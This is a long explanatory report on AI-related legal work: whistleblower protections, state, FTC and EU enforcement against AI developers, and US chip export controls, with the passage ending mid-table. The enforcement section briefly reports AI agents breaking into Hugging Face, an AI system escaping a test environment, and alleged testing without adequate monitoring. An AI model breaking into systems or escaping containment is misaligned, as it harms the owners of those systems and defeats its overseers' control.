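Most whistleblower statutes protect workers who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries staff at AI developers breaks no law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model anyway. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee fired for reporting this to the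 government would have any legal remedy.

California's SB 53, which passed later that year, only partly covers this example. It prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but tens of millions of dollars is far below its $1 billion threshold, and human-directed attacks do not count. The employee would have a clearer case if the release also broke the company's own published safety framework.

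Lawyers can sometimes bring a safety warning under laws that protect reports of illegality by presenting the danger as a future crime. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, alleging that his supervisor fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges in the complaint that he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including spreading weapons of mass destruction. Kim lost his job in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so his lawyers must rely on older California law, which protects reports of illegality. They may have to persuade the court that predicting a violation counts as reporting one.

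### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. Breaches of SB 53 count, so an engineer in any department can report that a large developer is ignoring its framework.

SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of "covered employees" could include everyone who works on information security, or only the team that handles catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which.

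Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The law does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Under the text in AGORA, they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. But the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the author, who may be easy to find if only five people knew about the problem.

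The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which should give the first official indication of how much employees use the law.

Critics say late amendments removed much of the protection. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 excluded them. Contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, and developers use them to test models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he could not recall the reasons for the changes.

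Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that wider protection could expose trade secrets and invite abuse. That argument supports limits on who can receive a report more strongly than limits on who can make one. A contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general puts trade secrets at no more risk than an employee who does the same.

SB 53 can protect employees before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's claim. The law covers reports of a foreseeable catastrophe, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

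### New York's law and its appeal to AI workers

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law protects private-sector workers, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Serious danger to a single person can be enough, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Workers must normally try to alert their employer before going to a public body. The labour law is broader than California's protection, but it mainly helps people who work in New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California.

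In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, anonymously if they wished. The appeal named no company or investigation, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). It mentioned the state's data security law, the federal anti-hacking law and the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force.

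James's office does not appear to have published how many people responded. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported that she set up a unit in November to enforce the law against AI companies, but it is unclear whether any tips contributed to that decision. An anonymous portal is useful only if someone in the office can understand and follow up a report about a failed model evaluation, so the unit may matter more than the appeal for tips.

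### Securities law, Europe and the federal bill

Two federal statutes protect people who report securities violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies, including those who report only to a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the SEC and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold.

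Neither statute protects a safety warning as such. The employee must connect the warning to investors, for example by showing that a prospectus described a test that never took place. This is easier once the employer has published a prospectus, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also bars companies, including private ones, from obstructing reports to the agency. A company can break the rule by having staff sign an agreement that would silence them. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

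In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as their relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Unlike California's law, it protects some disclosures to the public, such as those made when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from anywhere, but a researcher fired in San Francisco would struggle to use European protections against the developer.

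The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They could report to regulators, members of Congress or managers, and could not sign away these rights. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* described both the Senate bill and its House companion as pending.

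In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate's 50–46 vote then fell short of what was needed to bring that bill to the floor, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Negotiators from the two chambers could still add the amendment to the final text. If they don't, and the separate bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

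Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want it to do three more things: punish companies merely for imposing unlawful confidentiality agreements, protect unpaid outside testers, and state clearly that cancelling an employee's shares is retaliation. OpenAI's past conduct strengthens the case for the first and third.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing their *vested equity* (shares or similar rights they had already earned). The agreement was secret. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so former employees also depended on the company to let them sell. According to Vox, some had only seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

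Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the report, OpenAI apologised and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The press coverage led to these changes within days, before any court had considered whether the agreements were lawful.

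In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. Among other things, the group asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, which SB 53 now partly provides.

Whistleblowers also sent the SEC a letter alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements, according to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The SEC was a good choice because Rule 21F-17 made the wording of the agreements a possible violation, so the whistleblowers did not have to prove that any model was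 dangerous.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. It does not ban a promise not to criticise the company in public, so a lawyer still needs to read every exit agreement before the client signs.

### A first consultation

A hypothetical safety researcher in San Francisco works for a developer with revenue above $500 million. In its published framework, the developer promises an outside test of each new model's hacking ability before staff use it widely. She discovers that hundreds of engineers have been using a new model for a month without that test. She calls a lawyer on her own phone because her employer may monitor company devices.

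Privilege covers an employee's conversation with a lawyer even if she never hires that lawyer. Federal law also lets her reveal trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the lawyer starts by looking for a possible violation.

The lawyer finds the version of the framework that was in force when the engineers started using the model. "We will commission an outside test" is a commitment, while "we may seek outside input" probably isn't. The company may also have dropped the promise without publishing the change yet, since it has 30 days to do so. If the promise still applied, breaking it violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects the employee. She doesn't have to show that she is a covered employee or that the model could kill more than 50 people. A contractor with the same information would probably have no protection under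 either law.

Next, the lawyer tells her how to preserve evidence. She should write a dated account of what she saw, who told her and where the documents are. She can keep her own contract, share agreements and performance reviews. She should not forward confidential files to a private account, search systems she doesn't need for her work or copy messages from the company's lawyers. Any of these could give the company a reason to dismiss or sue her. The state can demand documents from the company if the attorney general knows which ones to ask for.

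They then choose who should receive the report.

| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous internal channel | Directors see the reports every quarter | Managers may guess who wrote it |
| Manager, in her own name | Proves that the company knew she had reported | Exposes her immediately |
| California attorney general | Can sue over the broken framework | SB 53 does not guarantee confidentiality |
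| SEC | Possible award; anonymous if a lawyer files | Needs a breach of securities law |
| Journalist | Quick public pressure | No express protection under SB 53 |

Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because the company can claim that whoever dismissed her did not know she had reported anything. If she is willing to be identified, the lawyer might suggest a written report to a manager and another to the attorney general soon afterwards. If she wants to stay anonymous, reporting only to the attorney general may be better. If she were one of the company's lawyers, her duty of confidentiality would rule out most of the external options.

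Before a client sends anything, her lawyer works out what she could lose. She may have shares that vest in two months, or a visa that gives her only 60 days to find another employer if she loses her job. The lawyer also notes the filing deadlines, the shortest of which may be the 180 days for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

If the company dismisses the whistleblower, she must first show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden helps her considerably, but employers usually give another reason for the dismissal. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male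 colleague, which she denies.

### Who does the work and who pays

Employment firms that represent workers bring most retaliation suits, usually for a contingency fee. SB 53 lets a court order a developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. AI researchers' cases are attractive to these firms because the lost salary and shares can come to millions of dollars.

Specialist whistleblower firms look for cases that could bring an award. If a tip led to an $18 million SEC penalty, the whistleblower would receive $1.8 million to $5.4 million, and a lawyer taking a third of the award would earn $600,000 to $1.8 million. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington firm, also promotes the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Its paper *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes nearly $53 billion of federal civil fraud recoveries between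 1987 and 2023 to whistleblowers' tips. A developer that lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract might be liable under that act.

A researcher who reports that a developer has ignored its safety framework receives no award. Any fine under SB 53 goes to the state, and the federal bill would not add awards either, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If she keeps her job, she has no damages to share with a lawyer. Legal advice is therefore hardest to fund when it is most useful, before she speaks up or is fired. She can pay by the hour, find a lawyer who will work for free or go to a nonprofit.

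The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, gives guidance to people at frontier developers. The Signals Network supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm, represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research in 2021. Legal defence funds pay lawyers' bills with donations. The National Whistleblower Center mainly campaigns for better laws. Its founder, Stephen Kohn, is also a partner at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which could gain clients from the federal bill it supports.

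Few lawyers can expect to represent only employees of AI companies, because there are too few public cases to support many full-time practices. Lawyers usually enter the field through a firm that represents workers, where they learn to interview frightened clients, build timelines and negotiate exit agreements. Experience at the SEC or the Labor Department, which handles Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, is also useful. A lawyer who already represents workers can take on clients from AI companies by learning to read safety frameworks and system cards, and can volunteer with one of the nonprofits. Lawyers at large firms will often have a conflict of interest.

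## What do government enforcement lawyers do about AI?

Government enforcement lawyers investigate companies on the public's behalf and can seek fines or orders that change how a company behaves. They don't need an injured client or a share of the damages, so they can take cases that private lawyers cannot afford. Their main employers in this field are US state attorneys general, the FTC, Europe's national data protection authorities and the EU's AI Office.

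### From a tip to a court order

A case usually starts with a complaint, a news story or a tip from an employee. The lawyer first asks whether the alleged conduct would break a law the office enforces. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework promised, which would violate California's SB 53. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A lawyer could begin checking such a complaint without OpenAI's help by comparing the company's published framework with its published safety report.

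The enforcement lawyer next demands documents. US enforcement agencies can normally issue an investigative subpoena before they sue anyone, and a judge becomes involved only if the company resists. The lawyer has to word the subpoena carefully, because a company can fight a demand for "all documents about safety" as too broad. It is harder to refuse a request for every alert that the company's monitoring software raised in June and the messages of the staff who reviewed them. The company's lawyers then negotiate deadlines and search terms and withhold what they consider privileged.

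Investigators often do technical analysis alongside the document review. To test a chatbot, they might open accounts as 13-year-olds and repeat the same conversation dozens of times, because the answers vary. They record the date and the model's version, since the company may replace the model before trial. To investigate how an AI system escaped a test environment, they need network settings and logs that only the developer or its contractors hold. The lawyer decides what the tests must prove and finds an expert who can defend them under questioning.

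Few enforcement offices have many engineers. The FTC created an Office of Technology in 2023 to support its investigators. State attorneys general have a joint AI task force that works with experts to identify emerging problems, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the task force's partners. Both companies know the technology well, but an office investigating OpenAI needs advice from someone else.

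Government lawyers usually negotiate with a company before suing it. They set out their evidence, the company responds, and the two sides discuss what the company will change and pay. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The state alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy by advertising a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures and to disclose known harmful uses of its products.

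After a settlement, the lawyer monitors compliance by reading the company's reports and following up on new complaints. The settlement can give the office more power over the company than it had before, because proving that a company broke a specific promise is easier than proving that its original conduct was deceptive. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring give two attorneys general this kind of power over the company.

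### New York's two offices

New York divides enforcement of its RAISE Act between the attorney general and the state's financial regulator. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the act takes effect. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) quotes James's statement in the announcement that AI "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy".

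ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and give the office's other investigators technical help. It will also handle privacy, cybersecurity, online safety and digital scams, such as fake videos of celebrities promoting investments. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel to the office's Economic Justice Division, which will house the unit. ASSET will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology and was still recruiting when James announced it, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

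The Department of Financial Services runs the other office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which receives the developers' reports. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who taught compliance at Fordham's law school. Gilman had been general counsel of Theta Lake, an AI security company. His appointment and Phillips's show that people can enter this work from a company's compliance department or from inside a public office.

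The table draws on EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) and FingerLakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

| | ASSET | DIGIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent body | Attorney general's office | Department of Financial Services |
| Main work | Investigates and sues | Registers large developers; receives incident reports and quarterly risk assessments |
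| Tips | From workers and consumers, through the attorney general's office | From the public, about suspected critical safety incidents; can forward them to other agencies |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each, through the courts | Civil penalties for certain disclosure and payment violations |
| Publications | Policy proposals | Annual report on incidents and the safety of frontier models |
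| Money | Attorney general's budget | Charges that large developers must pay |

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Both large and smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but according to EconoTimes, the attorney general can sue only large ones under the act.

Dividing the work this way creates a practical risk because DIGIT will see the reports first but ASSET will decide whether to sue, so a suspicious report has to move quickly from one office to the other. One advantage of placing DIGIT in the financial regulator is that the department already has technology specialists and a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

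New York is also building technical capacity outside both offices. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) describes a centre where more than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems independently, using a $500 million public-private computing project. They can study models open to the public, but for an unreleased model, investigators would still depend on the developer's records or cooperation.

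ASSET may bring more cases under older laws than under the RAISE Act. Operators of AI companions must take reasonable steps to detect users' suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a person. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Nelson Mullins, so a 67-day breach could cost more than a first violation of the RAISE Act. Another law, on chatbot features that are unsafe for children, takes effect in June 2027. New York has also widened its general consumer law to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, and Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* predicts considerable enforcement as a result. Under the wider law, ASSET could challenge a chatbot designed to exploit lonely users even if the company had told them nothing false.

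### California's case against OpenAI

Under California's SB 53, AI developers send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law, according to Latham & Watkins. But the office mainly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes and has no tradition of supervising companies. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models. The audits could later give the state's lawyers better evidence.

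California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its largest AI case, against OpenAI, rests on other accusations. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August into how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

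California alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also claims public nuisance. The nonprofits seeking to freeze frontier AI development had used the same legal theory four days earlier. Attorney General Bonta does not face their problem with standing, because California law authorises him to sue on behalf of the public.

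Much of the complaint concerns the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents. These are allegations, and a company may have legitimate objections to a broad subpoena. The state sued less than two months after serving the September subpoena. A lawsuit gives the state discovery under a judge's supervision, so suing can be the quickest way to get documents from a company that resists.

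General consumer law may also expose a developer to larger penalties than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition statutes allow civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled consumer as a separate violation. At that rate, the penalties for 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, and ChatGPT has many millions of users in the state.

### Character.AI's chats and the FTC's inquiry

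Enforcement lawyers can also intervene in a company's sale. Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026 together with users' private conversations. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed it because the plan had no safeguards for those users, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Such an objection has to come before the sale, because once a buyer has read the conversations or used them for training, nobody can undo that.

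The FTC has taken a slower approach to companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, how they make money from engagement and how they enforce age limits. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting any particular violation.

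The lawyers on a 6(b) study draft the questions, press for full answers and look for patterns across companies. The FTC can use what it learns in a later case, but the study cannot end in a fine. The agency does not appear to have published any findings from its chatbot study. Its study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, and its study of investments in AI developers took one year. A product can change completely in that time, so a 6(b) study is more useful for informing legislation than for protecting children who use a chatbot today.

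### European privacy regulators

Italy's data protection authority brought the first major European case against an AI developer. In March 2023 it forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to report a data breach and had lacked proper age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

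The 2023 order changed the product within weeks, while the fine came twenty months later and was eventually overturned. Similarly, in August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and made the commitment permanent in September, without a fine. In both cases the company had an urgent reason to cooperate because the regulator was threatening its access to users or data.

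### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the interface that customers use or by inspecting the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A scientific panel can alert the office to a dangerous model.

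The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk or, as a last resort, withdraw the model from the EU market. It can make a provider's promises binding and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. No US state frontier law allows fines near that size or expressly empowers the state to withdraw a model.

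The Office had not announced any fines by early December. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Office's first cases are likely to concern newer models.

Lawyers at the EU's AI Office interpret the AI Act, draft requests for information and make sure the provider can see and answer the case against it, because the EU's courts can annul a decision that denies those rights. They work with engineers who assess the evidence of risk. The Commission has said the Office has more than 125 staff, but that figure includes economists, technologists and people who promote AI research. The Commission does not publish the number of lawyers who investigate providers.

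There are three common ways to work at the European Commission. *Permanent officials* pass a general EU recruitment competition, which can take a year or more. *Contract agents* apply to a specific call or through a standing database and usually work for the Commission for up to six years. *Seconded national experts* remain employees of their own government or regulator and work in Brussels temporarily. Candidates for the first two normally need EU citizenship and two EU languages. Lawyers at national data protection authorities are well placed for a secondment because they already know how to run an investigation and write a decision that can withstand an appeal.

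### Does enforcement change what companies do?

The AI laws are too new to judge, so the best evidence comes from eight years of European privacy enforcement, which looks very weak on two figures. noyb, the Austrian privacy group, reported in 2023 that authorities had not decided 85.9 per cent of its more than 800 complaints. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, has imposed about €4.04 billion in privacy fines, of which about €4.02 billion was uncollected.

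noyb's figure needs careful reading. Roughly 650 of the complaints were about cookie banners and came in two batches, in 2021 and 2022, and another 101 concerned transfers of data to the United States. One difficult legal question could therefore delay hundreds of complaints at once. Some website owners also changed their banners without waiting for a decision. The figure shows that authorities are slow, but it doesn't show that they would ignore 86 per cent of unrelated complaints. A broader measure also suggests weak enforcement, however. By noyb's analysis of official statistics, only about 1.3 per cent of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

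The Irish fines remain uncollected mainly because of appeals. Fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn make up nearly all of the €4.04 billion. A company has 28 days to appeal, and if it does, it pays nothing until the case ends. Even without an appeal, the regulator must ask a court to confirm the fine before collecting it. Some appeals also had to wait while the EU's courts decided whether WhatsApp could challenge the role of other countries' regulators in its fine.

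Delay weakens a fine because a company can earn a return on the money while it appeals, and it may win the appeal. At 4 per cent a year, a company would earn €48 million for each year it delayed paying €1.2 billion, the size of Meta's largest Irish fine. Enforcement lawyers can reduce this problem by also seeking orders about the company's conduct, though companies can ask courts to suspend those orders too.

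The AI Office is better placed to collect fines. An appeal against a Commission fine does not automatically suspend it, and a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Office is more likely to have difficulty proving its case, because experts disagree about whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model. A violation such as setting a cookie without consent is easy to check.

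Staffing also matters. OpenAI alone had roughly 90 lawyers in October 2025, not counting outside firms, while ASSET is still hiring its first team. States can narrow the gap by working together, as they did over Character.AI. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share developers' confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Those states would not have to demand the same documents themselves, but each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

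For catastrophic risks, enforcement lawyers' most valuable tools are probably access to documents and the power to stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. California's suit will test whether a court will order a developer to change how it contains its models when the incidents so far have involved intrusions but no deaths.

### Pay, politics and leaving

Enforcement lawyers earn much less than the lawyers they oppose. The main federal pay scale, which covers the FTC, stops below $200,000, so the agency's most senior staff lawyers earn less than the $225,000 that a new graduate typically gets at a very large firm. State attorneys general often start new lawyers at or below $100,000. Contract agents with law degrees at the European Commission start at roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month, plus allowances. American public lawyers can have their remaining federal student loans cancelled after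 ten years of qualifying payments, which narrows the gap considerably for graduates with large debts.

In return, enforcement lawyers get responsibility early. A lawyer at a state office may question an executive under oath a few years out of law school, while a peer at a large firm is still reviewing documents.

Federal jobs have become harder to get and less secure. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025 and later replaced the freeze with strict limits. That year, the FTC's chairman told Congress that the agency would shrink from roughly 1,300 staff to about 1,100. States are therefore a better prospect for a graduate who wants to enforce AI law, and ASSET and DIGIT are both recruiting.

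A change of leadership can also undo finished work. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews, arguing that it could flood websites with fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside the order, saying that the complaint did not support finding a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Politics can affect state offices too, because voters elect most attorneys general and a successor may have other priorities. In the EU, national data protection authorities are legally independent of their governments, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose leaders also negotiate trade with the United States.

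Lawyers who leave government face limits on their next job. Former US federal employees may never represent someone else before the government in a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. New York has a similar lifetime rule and bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years. For two years after leaving, EU staff must notify the Commission of any new job, and the Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it conflicts with the EU's interests.

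Professional rules restrict a law firm less when it hires a former government lawyer than when it hires a lawyer who changes sides in private practice. Under the Model Rules, the firm can keep a case that the lawyer handled in government if it screens the lawyer from the work and the fees and notifies the agency. California allows this too. A former ASSET lawyer could join a firm that defends OpenAI without forcing the firm to drop OpenAI as a client. Under the same rule, the lawyer could join a firm that represents injured users but could not use confidential government information about OpenAI against the company.

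## What do export control and national security lawyers do about AI?

Export control lawyers work on the rules about who may obtain sensitive American technology abroad. For AI, these rules mainly cover chips. National security lawyers handle a wider range of matters, including sanctions, foreign investment and disputes over military contracts. Most of the law in this field is American, but the EU has its own list of goods with military uses, and its member states issue the export licences.

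### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy across a border in minutes. They are physical goods, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. Developers also need so many that their orders are hard to hide. Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state frontier laws would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. US law covers most of these chips even when a factory in Taiwan made them, because the factory relies on American technology.

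The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has sometimes loosened the controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, moved some chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on renting the same kinds of chips.

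### How a licence decision works

The lawyer first classifies the item. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them fall under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The lawyer then asks where the item is going, who will use it and for what, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement. A buyer may appear on the Entity List, the government's list of organisations that need a licence for American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that extends such restrictions to listed companies' affiliates. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless the bureau prolongs it, so counsel also has to check the buyer's owners against the current text.

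If the company needs a licence and no exception covers the export, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It must keep its records for five years. When a company finds that it has shipped something without a required licence, its lawyer investigates and advises whether to report the mistake. Reporting usually reduces the penalty. The company may have to stop servicing the goods in the meantime. Civil fines can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

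| US body | Role in chip controls | What its lawyers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, in the Commerce Department | Writes rules, decides on licences, imposes civil fines | Draft rules, advise licensing officers, settle cases |
| State, Defense and Energy Departments | Review licence applications | Advise on objections and conditions |
| Treasury Department | Runs sanctions and reviews foreign investment | Draft sanctions, examine deals |
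| Justice Department | Prosecutes wilful violations | Build criminal cases with federal investigators |
| National Security Council | Coordinates policy for the president | Resolve legal disputes between agencies |

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But under the BIS guidance, the subsidiary could still rent identical chips from a nearby data centre.

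The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre that already has the chips later starts supplying such a company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

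Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Those chips would need more than ten years to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at one site, though a laboratory could still spread smaller jobs across several unconnected data centres.

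The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The rule narrows the ways chip factories can show that a foreign customer's advanced design does not need a licence. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification for AI model weights. BIS never enforced that rule, but its repeal leaves the controls even more focused on hardware.

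### A Chinese laboratory's subsidiary asks to rent chips

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 2,000 H200 chips. In December 2026, a Singapore company owned by a Shanghai laboratory asks to rent 1,000 of them for a year to train a language model. The operator needs a licence before it provides the service.

| Fact | In this example | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimate parent | Shanghai | Headquarters outside Macau and the embargoed countries |
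| Computing power | 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million units | 700 chips, or 11.1 million units, if no other capacity counts |
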